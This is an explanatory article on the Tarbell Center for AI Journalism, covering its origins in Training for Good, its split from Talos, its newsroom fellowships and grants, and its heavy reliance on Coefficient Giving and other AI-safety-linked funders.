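# The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism: from a Training for Good fellowship to an independent organisation

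## How did a fellowship inside Training for Good become a separate organisation?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tarbell) is a nonprofit that trains journalists to cover artificial intelligence and pays for them to work as reporters for nine months in newsrooms such as *TIME*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review*. It also makes grants. In October 2026 it pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, Tani reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026).

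The name honours Ida Tarbell (1857–1944), an American investigative journalist. Her history of the Standard Oil Company, published in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 to 1904, documented how John D. Rockefeller's firm had forced out its competitors. The US Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in 1911.

The fellowship came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its members have mostly worked on global poverty, farmed animal welfare and "existential risks", meaning events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Some treat catastrophic risk from AI as a top priority. EA also has several organisations that steer people into careers, and Tarbell began inside one of these, Training for Good.

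### Training for Good and its first year

Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that trains would-be founders for two months and gives them seed money, launched Training for Good (TFG) in 2021. Joey (2021) announced it in *Presenting* on 7 October as one of five new charities, which also included the Shrimp Welfare Project and Healthier Hens. TFG received $175,000, the largest of the five grants. Its co-founders were Cillian Crosson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson, who had experience designing and running training.

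They started from two problems. By Joey's account, most of the more than 6,000 committed effective altruists wanted a career that did a lot of good, but many could not find a way into one. Meanwhile, the money available for EA causes had grown faster than the number of people able to use it. TFG planned to pilot four courses within a year, none of them on journalism: salary negotiation for people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate, careers in the civil service, a retreat for experienced executives, and grantmaking.

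Training for Good (TFG) tried about seven programmes and had discontinued six of them by late 2022. The table is based on what TFG told the EA community at the time.

| Discontinued programme | What it offered | Scale | Outcome, by TFG's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impactful Policy Careers | Help with planning a career in policy | Two days in December 2021, then four weeks in March 2022 | Several participants changed jobs; former trainees and interns took the course over |
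| Red Team Challenge | Training in how to criticise important EA ideas | 35 people in 10 teams | Some teams published their critiques |
| Negotiating for Good | Salary negotiation | 35 people | Self-rated confidence rose from 2.3 to 3 out of 5; TFG doubted that the net effect was good |
| Impact Grantmaking | A six-week course in giving money away | About 10 people | Largely a failure, since most participants had no funds to give |
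| Capacity Ventures | A three-day online bootcamp for entrepreneurs | About 10 people | One round only |
| Coaching | Subsidised professional coaching | 20 EA leaders and promising individuals | None reported |

Participants liked the negotiation course and came out more confident, but their high ratings gave TFG very little evidence of whether it led them to do more good. TFG worried that a pay rise might keep someone in a job with modest donations when they could have done more good working on a problem directly, or might discourage someone else from moving to a far better-paid career.

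### Why fellowships, and why journalism

TFG kept one programme, the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which it had launched in June 2022 with 12 fellows. They studied AI and European policymaking over the summer, and about half then worked at think tanks for some months. (TFG counted seven placements in one part of its update and six in another.) TFG judged this fellowship much more valuable than anything else it had tried, and decided to run only programmes of the same type.

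Part of the reason was that TFG expected to see within about six months whether a placement programme was working, since by then employers would either have offered the fellows full-time roles or not. It could then expand what worked and fix or drop the rest. TFG also wanted fewer steps in its "theory of change", the chain of events by which a programme should lead to its result. A fellow on a placement is already doing the work, while a career workshop only helps if the participant goes on to choose a path, apply and get hired.

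TFG also believed that it could run such fellowships without expertise in the careers themselves. Its job was to find suitable entry-level openings, arrange stipends, mentors and host organisations, and pick good candidates. This made it possible for a team of trainers to consider running a journalism programme.

TFG chose journalism because it was looking for careers with a lot of potential influence that altruistic people seldom entered for lack of a clear way in. It thought of the EA movement as holding a portfolio of talent. Each extra person on a crowded path adds less than the one before, and nobody can be sure which paths are best, so it makes sense to move some people into careers where the movement has hardly anyone. Policy and journalism both fitted. Journalists, TFG wrote, could encourage the adoption of good policies, hold powerful actors to account and "inspire readers to take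 specific high-impact actions". Most editors would see holding the powerful to account as part of their job, but the other two aims are closer to advocacy.

TFG had little evidence to support copying the format when it did so. It opened applications for the Tarbell Fellowship in September 2022, around the time the first EU fellows were due to begin their placements, so it could not yet have known whether any of them would get a job.

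### From global poverty to AI alone

On 2 September 2022, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)* (Cillian_ and Training for Good, 2022) invited early-career journalists to spend a year covering "important topics such as global poverty and existential risks". (Cillian_ is Crosson's username on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.) Training for Good added animal welfare to the list in its update later that year. The fellowship was to be mostly remote, with a stipend of up to $50,000 that Training for Good said could support either placements at publications or freelancing. More than 950 people applied.

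The first fellows' interests were as broad as the call. Of the four whose next steps Tarbell described in a later funding appeal, only one was going to cover risks from AI. Another expected to cover global development, a third expected to cover nuclear policy and national security, and the fourth was writing about intimate partner violence for the *New Yorker*.

A year later, the fellowship had dropped its other subjects. On 28 September 2023, *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (Cillian_, 2023) called for early-career journalists "interested in covering artificial intelligence". In its appeal for 2024, Tarbell promised to "focus exclusively" on fellows covering AI. Every fellow would now take an eight-week course on AI and then a nine-month placement at a major newsroom, which made the programme much more like Training for Good's Brussels fellowship. The format was similar in October 2026, when the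 Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page offered three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom.

In the 2024 call, Crosson gave reasons to train AI reporters, but he does not seem to have explained publicly why the fellowship dropped other subjects, such as malaria and factory farming. He argued that researchers could lose control of advanced AI, that malicious actors could use it as a weapon, and that a flood of persuasive misinformation could undermine democracy. He thought these dangers got much less attention than they deserved, and that people who worried about them rarely considered journalism.

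Several circumstances may explain the turn to AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, almost three months after the first call, and AI became one of the biggest stories in the news. TFG's other fellowship already dealt with AI, so a single curriculum could serve both, and in the summer of 2023 TFG was advertising for one person to design AI training for both journalists and EU policymakers. Funding may also have influenced the decision. In September 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $999,000 for TFG from its programme on global catastrophic risks. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* entry reproduces the grant note, which describes the fellowship as being for journalists interested in "emerging technologies (especially artificial intelligence)", nearly the same phrase that Crosson used in his call that month. The foundation may have wanted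 an AI fellowship, or it may have repeated TFG's description of a decision already taken, but the dates are too close together to tell.

### The split into Talos and Tarbell

In late 2022 TFG planned an external review. It said it might favour policy programmes in future if its policy fellowship drastically outperformed its journalism fellowship, or journalism programmes if the reverse happened. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* profile later listed a review of the policy fellowship for October 2023 and a follow-up on the Tarbell Fellowship for March 2024.

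In late 2023, without waiting for the follow-up, Training for Good advertised for an executive director to lead "Talos Institute", a new organisation for AI policy careers in Europe that was "spinning out of Training for Good". It was due to launch in 2024 with the EU Tech Policy Fellowship as its main programme. Probably by spring 2024, Talos was recruiting fellows in its own name and calling itself independent.

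The clearest statement that TFG had split comes from about a year after the advertisement, when the new body, by then called Talos Network, was short of money. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, David Conrad, Talos's talent lead, wrote that TFG "has now split into Talos Network and Tarbell", each with a budget of more than $1.5 million in 2024. The appeal is undated, but another version said Talos's funding would run out in January 2025, which places it near the end of 2024.

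Conrad also introduced Talos as "formerly Training for Good", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier advertisement. Talos may have spun out of TFG, leaving the journalism fellowship behind, or it may be TFG under a new name, in which case Tarbell was the one that left. Tarbell was still collecting donations under the TFG name in about 2024. Most likely, TFG's two programmes each grew into a separate organisation and kept using the old name where convenient, and TFG did not continue as a third organisation.

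Neither side appears to have published an announcement of the split or a reason for it. TFG's advertisement focused on growth. TFG was doubling the policy fellowship to two cohorts a year, and it suggested that Talos might host events to teach policymakers about the risks of advanced AI, or become a think tank. An organisation with those plans would have been an awkward host for reporters who cover AI policy. That could well have influenced Crosson, but this is an inference from what the two organisations do, and he does not seem to have said so.

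Crosson led both Talos and Tarbell for a while. At the time of Conrad's appeal, he was interim executive director of Talos and about to leave to concentrate on Tarbell while Talos looked for a new chief executive. He is now executive director and president of the Tarbell Center, which had a team of 12 in October 2026 according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Tarbell's more recent biographies of him give 2022 as the year he founded Tarbell, which is when he launched the fellowship as a project of TFG. The separate organisation came later. Talos has also continued, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) notice recorded a grant of $129,000 for its fellowship.

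### Becoming a charity

The legal separation took longer than the practical one. Donors in the United States can deduct a gift from their taxable income if the recipient is recognised by the Internal Revenue Service as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Tarbell at first lacked this recognition and relied on fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives donations on behalf of a project without charitable status. Its sponsor was Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland. Tarbell told donors that it operated as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA ('doing business as') Training for Good". Donations to Tarbell therefore went to the Maryland trust, which held the money under Training for Good's name.

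On a later donation page, Tarbell described itself as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc., an independent 501(c)(3) public charity with its own Employer Identification Number, 33-3721895. It gave no date for the change, but it probably became a charity in its own right between 2024 and the autumn of 2025. Tarbell listed its 2024 placements alongside the statement about fiscal sponsorship, so the sponsorship was in force in 2024 or shortly afterwards. The page with the new number includes an appeal for up to $200,000 in matched donations. Tarbell ran the same appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, and last posted an update on the matching there on 17 September 2025. The Tarbell Center's account on the Effective Altruism Forum dates from January 2025, which is consistent with this range but weak evidence for it, because users can change an account's name.

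By then Tarbell had expanded beyond the fellowship. It had begun giving reporters grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual pieces of work on AI, and offering residencies to senior writers who wanted time for longer projects. One resident, Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*, stayed on to run *Transformer*, a publication about AI that Tarbell founded in-house.

Crosson wanted Tarbell to grow much larger still. While under fiscal sponsorship, it set out to grow tenfold within five years and to support 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029. That would make it comparable in "size and impact" to the Pulitzer Center, a Washington nonprofit that has paid for reporting around the world since 2006 and is separate from the Pulitzer Prizes. When recruiting staff, Crosson described the goal as matching the Pulitzer Center's size and prestige by 2029. In 2025 Tarbell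 raised its target to 10,000 stories by 2030. If size means budget, tenfold growth from 2024 would take Tarbell past $15 million a year. Roush's *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (2026) describes a grants programme that is to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027, which would account for a good part of that increase.

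## How do the placements work, and what have they produced?

The Tarbell Center takes on one cohort of fellows a year and spends about six months choosing it. For the 2027–28 fellowship, journalists and subject-matter experts had to apply between 28 September and 22 November 2026. Tarbell sets a work test in December and January, then interviews candidates in January and February. Newsrooms hold their own interviews in February and March, which gives them a say in which fellow they get, and Tarbell settles the final list in late March.

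Most applicants must already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong. Tarbell rarely sponsors visas and needs the host newsroom's approval to do so. In September 2026 its partner newsrooms were in Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington.

Tarbell has changed how it describes the applicants it wants. In *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, the call for that year's cohort, it described ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, it asked for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. Someone who thinks the risks are overblown could fit the second description but hardly the first.

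### Training and placement

Before they enter a newsroom, fellows take a remote course on AI and journalism that starts in June. In 2027 it will run full time for nine weeks, with guest lectures and graded assignments. That is more than four times as many hours as the 2024 course, which took about ten hours a week for eight weeks. In August fellows meet for a week of talks, workshops and networking, and Tarbell pays for their travel and accommodation.

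From September to May, each fellow works as a reporter at a host newsroom. Tarbell pays the fellow, and the newsroom's editors supervise the work. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025), Tani quotes Crosson as saying that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns *The Verge*, told Tani that fellows worked under editors there. *The Verge*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Information* largely treated their fellows like junior employees.

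A free reporter is attractive to a newsroom that is short of money. NBC News took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Semafor, which published Tani's article, had a fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work, and Tani did not say why.

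A placement that goes well can continue for another year. Tarbell told 2025 applicants that it was open to paying for an extension if both sides wanted one.

### Pay and cohorts

Tarbell offered up to $50,000 in its first years, but it was not always clear whether this was a total or an annual rate. Crosson's call for 2024 offered up to $50,000 for the whole placement, but in an appeal to donors Tarbell described the same sum as "pro rata", which would come to at most $37,500 for nine months.

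Pay has since risen a good deal. Tarbell opened applications for 2025 with the old maximum, but by that September it was telling donors that the maximum was $70,000. For 2026 it offered $60,000 to $80,000, and $90,000 to $110,000 for a new group of senior fellows with at least five years' experience in journalism or AI, as Roush reported in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (2026). The 2027–28 rates are higher still, and senior fellows now need at least seven years of professional experience, according to Roush's *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (2026). The lowest salary offered is now one and a half times the highest in 2023. Within each range, pay depends on the cost of living in the host city and, for ordinary fellows, on experience.

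| Cohort | Fellows | Pay | Host newsrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 full-time | Up to $50,000 | *TIME* (three fellows), Coda (one); another freelanced for the *New Yorker* |
| 2024 | 7 | Up to $50,000 | *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review*, *The Information* and others |
| 2025 | 16 | Up to $50,000, later $70,000 | Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, NBC News, *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review* and others |
| 2026 | 20 planned, 5 of them senior | $60,000–$80,000; senior $90,000–$110,000 | Partners by October 2026 included NPR, CBS News, CNBC and *USA Today* |
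| 2027–28 | Not yet chosen | $75,000–$120,000; senior $115,000–$135,000 | Not yet settled |

Tarbell told donors that it had selected five full-time fellows for the first cohort, but Crosson's call for 2024 listed seven in total. The other two were probably part-time. Tarbell planned to take five fellows again in 2024 but took seven, then more than doubled the number in 2025.

The figure of 20 for 2026 comes from plans the Tarbell Center made in 2025, and the final number may have been different. Tarbell also hoped to sign up at least five outlets as prominent as the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. In July 2026, while the new cohort was in training, it posted partner logos on its website, including those of NPR, CBS News, *Fortune*, CNBC, *Scientific American*, *Science*, TechCrunch and the *Seattle Times*. Many of these outlets probably took a fellow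 that autumn, though partners do not necessarily have one every year.

Some of the newsrooms that host Tarbell fellows are small or specialised, though Tarbell usually describes its hosts as "major". The 12 it named when it opened applications for 2025 included *TIME* and the *Los Angeles Times*, but also Lawfare, which covers law and national security, and the newsletters Platformer, ChinaTalk and Understanding AI. A specialist outlet may be a better place to learn the subject, since the editors know it well, but its stories will usually reach far fewer people.

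### What the fellows have published

The fellows Tarbell has named include Harry Booth at *TIME*, Rocket Drew at *The Information*, Aisha Down at the *Guardian*, Vincent Chow at the *South China Morning Post* and Nilesh Christopher at the *Los Angeles Times*.

In a late-2025 appeal the Tarbell Center listed a dozen stories that it was proud to have supported. It mixed fellows' work with stories it had funded through grants, but at least three of them ran in newsrooms that had regularly taken fellows:

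- "Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI", in *TIME*, was about the lack of reliable ways to check whether an AI model is dangerous.
- "AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn", also in *TIME*, covered the danger that AI could be used to create a new disease.
- "Attorneys General Reprimand OpenAI for Child Safety", in *The Information*, reported that state law officers had rebuked the company over its protection of children.

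These stories are useful, but they mostly explain research or report what officials did. The list also includes investigations closer to Ida Tarbell's kind of journalism, such as one from the grants programme into the arms company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and *Politico*. Investigations take a long time, and a fellow who is new to a newsroom and has nine months there may not get to do many.

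Two outsiders have praised the fellows' work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that several fellows had interviewed him. He said they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than he was used to. Hobbhahn works in AI safety and was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, so he was not a neutral judge, but he described specific things that good training should improve. Tani thought editors should be wary of the arrangement, but he credited fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops". He said some of their stories had been positive about AI and others critical of OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic.

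### What happened to the alumni

Tarbell told donors in late 2025 that 42% of its alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. One version of the appeal applied this figure to "full-time fellowship alumni", and another to alumni in general.

The percentage almost certainly stands for five people. Only the 2023 and 2024 cohorts had finished by then, and together they had 12 full-time fellows, assuming that all seven in 2024 were full-time. Five out of 12 is 42%. Including the two extra fellows from 2023 would lower it to 36%. Among 12 fellows, one job more or fewer would have changed the figure by about eight percentage points.

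Two of the five people with newsroom jobs were probably from the first cohort, since *TIME* had hired one fellow and Semafor another by the time Tarbell was raising money for 2024. That would leave three from the 2024 cohort. Of the other first-cohort fellows, one had received philanthropic funding for his journalism and another had a piece coming out in the *New Yorker*.

Tarbell said the other alumni were freelancing, had accepted 12-month extensions at their host newsrooms, or had moved into "impactful roles outside of journalism". It did not say how many had done each. An extension keeps a reporter on the subject, but Tarbell still funds it, so it does not show that the newsroom would pay for the job itself. Alumni who left journalism may be doing valuable work, but they no longer add to the number of reporters who understand AI.

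Five out of 12 is a respectable result for people starting out in an industry that is cutting jobs. It is much harder to say how much of it is due to Tarbell, because the first cohort was chosen from more than 950 applicants and some of those selected would probably have found newsroom jobs anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out would help, but Tarbell does not seem to have published one. The 42% also includes any journalism job at a leading outlet, whether or not the person covers AI.

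Crosson set a more specific test in the appeal for 2024. He thought it 60% likely that, in five years' time, at least one in five of that year's fellows would be working at newsrooms with more than five million monthly readers and devoting at least 20% of their writing to AI. This was a cautious forecast, because he expected to take five fellows and only one would have had to meet the test. He actually took seven, which raised the number needed to two.

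It is too early to judge the forecast, which is for around 2029. If three of the 2024 fellows did have jobs at leading outlets by late 2025, it was on track. However, some of those outlets may be too small to count as leading, and the fellows would have to stay in the field for several more years.

Tarbell's own figures remain the main evidence on its alumni. An external review could have provided better evidence, but neither the planned review of Training for Good's policy fellowship nor the follow-up on the journalism fellowship appears to be public.

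### Grants, residencies and *Transformer*

Tarbell's other programmes are mostly for working journalists. It also planned a six-month pilot for 2024, called Tarbell Voices, to train 10 to 20 people, from early-career journalists to AI policy experts, and help them place articles. By 2025 Voices was no longer among its main programmes.

The reporting grants pay for individual pieces of work. Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can apply, and the money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's time, as Roush noted in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (2026). Tarbell had supported more than 25 projects by September 2025. For 2026, it raised the maximum grant from $15,000 to $20,000 and hoped to increase its annual grants budget from $400,000 to $800,000. In its July 2026 round, Tarbell asked for stories on subjects including AI companies,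 AI policy, government and military use of AI, and the effects of AI on work.

Residencies give senior journalists time to learn about AI or work on a longer project. By September 2025, Tarbell had supported three residents: Hashim; Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at *Rest of World* who was covering AI in China; and Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at the *New York Times*. Popper spent six months researching AI and exploring ideas for journalism projects before joining Bloomberg as an editor. Tarbell wanted to support eight residents a year by 2027, for six to 12 months each.

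Tarbell itself publishes *Transformer*, which Hashim edits and which has a declared point of view. In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, *Transformer*'s staff wrote that there was a "non-negligible chance" that society was close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and that this technology could pose risks to society as a whole. They did not claim to know how likely this was or when it might happen, and they promised to publish a range of opinions. *Transformer* says it is editorially independent of Tarbell and its donors, and that its work does not represent the views of Tarbell's fellows. In September 2025 it had just over 6,000 subscribers. Tarbell wanted more than 40,000, with a team of five.

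### Paying for newsrooms' projects

In October 2026, Tarbell announced a $10 million fund that pays news organisations directly. A year earlier, it was planning only a pilot to distribute $500,000 to newsrooms in 2026.

Its first two grants both support work at NPR, the American public radio network. One gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that Roush said would launch in October in partnership with NPR. The hosts are Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who previously presented the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. Newton also founded Platformer, one of the host newsrooms for 2025. The other gives $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team for more reporting on how AI affects politics and money, according to Tani.

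*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that the new grants will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000, although Tarbell may make a few worth millions. A generative AI system drafted the article as a summary of Tani's report, and a human editor revised it. The article also puts Tarbell's total giving over the previous four years at about $400,000. That figure cannot include fellows' pay, since 16 fellows on even $30,000 each would have cost more in a single year. It probably refers to the reporting grants alone.

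After the first two awards, Tarbell has about $9.3 million left to give. If no grant exceeds $500,000, spending that would take at least 19 more. Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026. Tarbell is interested in new reporting teams, investigative units and AI sections at existing outlets, as well as new publications and series. Its priorities include AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI in China, and AI's potential benefits.

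In the fellowship, Tarbell helps choose a reporter, trains them and pays them, while the newsroom decides what they work on. With a project grant, Tarbell chooses which proposal to support, and the newsroom decides whom to hire and what to publish. A grant can also pay for editors, producers or a long investigation by experienced reporters, which a fellow's salary does not cover. NPR's $250,000 would cover two or three ordinary fellows at the 2027–28 rates.

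Project grants can therefore produce ambitious coverage sooner, but they may do less to increase the number of journalists who understand AI. Roose and Newton were already well-known technology journalists, so *Machine Gods* will add to the number who understand AI only if it also trains other people. The newsroom also has more to lose when a project grant ends. It has to find the money elsewhere or shrink a whole team or show, whereas the end of a fellowship means losing one reporter, who may take what they have learned to another job.

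## Who pays for Tarbell, and what do they think they are buying?

Host newsrooms don't pay for their fellows, so Tarbell depends on donors. Manifund's Tarbell Center entry in Trace, a database of AI safety grants, lists 17 donations totalling $25,993,457. The table gives the figures as of November 2026.

| Funder | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23,100,930 | 89% |
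| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven smaller donors | 7 | $39,193 | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies.

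These funders are not fully independent of each other. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Coefficient has given it money, as the Washington Examiner reported.

Trace leaves out the seed grant that launched Training for Good (TFG) and several donors listed in the Civic Tech Field Guide's Tarbell Center entry, which gives no amounts. These donors include the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, the Casey & Family Foundation and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The missing sums are probably small compared with Coefficient's. The Tarbell Center said in job advertisements from early 2026 that it had raised about $20 million since 2023, which is consistent with Trace if a few million more arrived later that year.

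### Money for journalism and money for Training for Good

Some of the early money also paid for policy training. Longterm Wiki's *EU Tech Policy Fellowship with ~10 trainees* lists grants to TFG, including one from the EA Infrastructure Fund in October 2022. That grant covered a year's pay for the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff, plus stipends for trainees entering "careers in AI governance, journalism, etc".

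Coefficient's 2023 grant also covered more than the fellowship. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, first announced $575,000 to support the Tarbell Fellowship, let one fellow stay on for longer and help with TFG's general running costs. It changed the amount to $999,000 in February 2025, according to the grant note on Longterm Wiki.

The two grants total about $1.6 million, and their split between journalism and policy is not public. The split makes little difference to the overall picture, because leaving out both grants would raise Coefficient's share to about 91%. Three other grants to TFG, worth about $644,000, were specifically for EU policy careers.

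### What the funders say the money is for

Open Philanthropy made the 2023 grant as part of its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", so it saw a journalism fellowship as one way to get more people working on those risks. It may have had other reasons for its later and much larger grants.

Tallinn's most recent gift, $807,000 in September 2026, was for general support, so Tarbell can spend it on any of its programmes.

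The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000 for Tarbell's reporting grants, not its fellowship (Future of Life Institute, *Tarbell*, 2025). The grants were for established journalists investigating "current & future harms from AI", and suggested topics included the inner workings of leading AI companies and their lobbying. Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, so this donation could have covered more than 40% of a year's awards.

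Tarbell has made somewhat different cases to different donors. In 2025 it wrote on Manifund, which many people in AI safety use, that advanced AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years and could lead to bioterrorism, mass unemployment or a loss of human control. It argued that good reporters could hold companies to their voluntary safety commitments and recognise early incidents as warnings. It also said that newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists were sceptical about such risks, and that few journalists had engaged deeply with the evidence.

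On Every.org, a general donation site, the Tarbell Center also warned of extinction, but it began with harms that people already suffer, such as deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams. It acknowledged that AI companies' talk of matching human abilities "may simply be marketing hype".

Many stories, such as an investigation into a company's lobbying, would please both audiences. But if a fellow studied the evidence and decided that the catastrophic risks were overblown, a donor who wanted better-informed reporting could call that a success, while one who wanted more concern about AI takeover probably would not.

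Some donors did want more public concern about AI. Nick Saraev, who covers AI on YouTube and gave $1,000, wrote on Manifund that publicly validating ideas such as misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) helps people take seriously what they now regard as science fiction. Aaron Gertler, who donated through Every.org, said only that AI was the world's most important story, "for good or ill", and needed more journalists.

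### What the money pays for

Tarbell's budget was $4 million in 2025, and it planned to reach $14 million by 2027, according to its *Program Director, Fellowship* advertisement. It also expected to grow from 10 staff to more than 20, according to its *Chief of Staff* advertisement. Actual spending may differ from these budgets.

Fellows' pay accounts for a smaller part of the budget than one might expect. The 2025 cohort had 16 fellows, and Tarbell initially offered them up to $50,000 each for the nine-month placement:

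- At $50,000 each, the cohort would cost $800,000, or 20% of the 2025 budget.
- At the later maximum of $70,000, it would cost $1.12 million, or 28%.

Both figures are upper limits, since some fellows may have received less. The placements also ran from September 2025 to May 2026, so more than half of the cost probably fell in 2026.

Even if Tarbell had paid the whole $1.12 million in 2025, plus $350,000 in reporting grants, it would have had about $2.5 million left for everything else, including staff, the training course, the summit, residencies and *Transformer*.

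The proportion may not change much as Tarbell grows. It planned to expand the fellowship to at least 30 people a year, with a budget of more than $3.5 million. At its 2027–28 rates for ordinary fellows, 30 people would cost between $2.25 million and $3.6 million, or 16% to 26% of a $14 million budget.

Grants to newsrooms will probably take up a much larger share of the budget. In September 2025 Tarbell was trying to raise $6.4 million for 2026, including $500,000 for a pilot of such grants. By the following March it was hiring someone to manage more than $2 million a year in grants of all kinds, which might grow to over $10 million "in the coming years if successful", according to its *Program Director, Grants* advertisement. Seven months later it announced the $10 million fund.

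### What potential donors thought of it

Three people who considered whether Tarbell deserved donations have published their reasons.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research was the most positive. He found fellows better prepared and more accurate than most journalists he dealt with, and thought they cared more about informing readers than about attention-grabbing headlines. He said that by "better" he did not mean that they shared his opinions. Hobbhahn was acting as a regrantor, meaning that Manifund gave him a budget to distribute, so the $10,000 he recommended was probably not his own money.

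Marcus Abramovitch, a donor in the EA community, gave $7,500 after talking to Crosson for about an hour and a half. He wanted much more coverage of AI and thought Tarbell had done the best job so far. But he worried that it was trying to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he said he had not done many calculations.

A rough calculation partly supports his worry. Tarbell's budgets for 2024 and 2025 add up to at least $5.5 million, and by September 2025 it had supported just over 50 journalists, or about $110,000 each, although many of them received only a reporting grant of $15,000 or less. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Tarbell, because the money also paid for *Transformer* and for building an organisation that could support more people later. Still, a donor could reasonably ask whether giving the money straight to reporters would achieve more.

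Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed Tarbell in his November 2025 guide for donors. He was unsure whether AI journalism needed more investment or whether people entering it needed fellowships, since he never had trouble finding tech reporting to write about. He said he would still be fine with Tarbell getting a good deal more money because it seemed "pretty unique". His doubts were mainly about the amount of coverage, but there can be plenty of articles about new models and very few long investigations, which Tarbell says newsrooms cannot afford.

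All three come from the AI safety community or move in circles close to it, and they were writing for people with similar views. Hobbhahn's evidence is the most useful because he had dealt with the fellows himself and, as an AI researcher, could spot mistakes about AI research. His background helps less in judging whether they chose the right stories or were tough enough on AI safety organisations such as his own. Abramovitch counted Hobbhahn's recommendation as a good sign, so the praise from these two is not fully independent. Editors who had worked with fellows and had no interest in AI safety would be better judges of their journalism.

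### Relying on one donor

If Coefficient stopped giving, Tarbell would probably have to shrink quickly. The other donors in Trace have together given less than $2.9 million since 2022. That would cover less than nine months of Tarbell's 2025 budget, or less than 11 weeks of its 2027 budget.

Tarbell seems to have reserves. It had raised about $20 million by early 2026, and its budgets suggest it had spent perhaps $6 million or $7 million by the end of 2025. The remaining $13 million or so would last more than three years at the 2025 rate of spending but less than one at the 2027 rate, so rapid growth makes Tarbell more dependent on its next large grant. If Coefficient pays in instalments, some of the money may not have arrived yet.

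Talos has already come close to running out of money. In January 2025, when Talos's funding was due to end, Coefficient granted it $461,000 for operating costs and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship.

Coefficient is trying to work with more donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would focus on advising major donors, especially those willing to support complicated causes. Their money could make Tarbell less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, but if the new donors follow Coefficient's advice, Tarbell will still depend on the judgement of the same staff.

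Tarbell has tried to raise money elsewhere, with limited success. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn already gave, offered matching money for Tarbell's 2025 appeal. The appeal on Every.org reached $42,428 of its $400,000 goal. An earlier one, while Tarbell was still under fiscal sponsorship, raised $7,530 from two supporters.

Abramovitch disliked these efforts. He thought matching campaigns and trying hard to raise money from outside Open Philanthropy were "a sort of tragedy of the commons" for the EA community. He did not explain further, but he probably meant that Open Philanthropy would fund Tarbell anyway, so other donors' money would do more good at projects without such a backer. For Tarbell, though, a dollar from someone else is worth more than a dollar from Coefficient, because it helps Tarbell survive if Coefficient leaves.

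Many nonprofit newsrooms have more kinds of income than Tarbell, which has little besides philanthropy. In the Institute for Nonprofit News' *2026 INN Index* (2026), 49% of the institute's members reported at least four revenue streams, such as grants, individual donations or advertising. Grants from four large foundations would count as only one stream. Most of Tarbell's known donors also have links to EA or AI safety, so a scandal or a change of priorities in that community could affect many of them at once.

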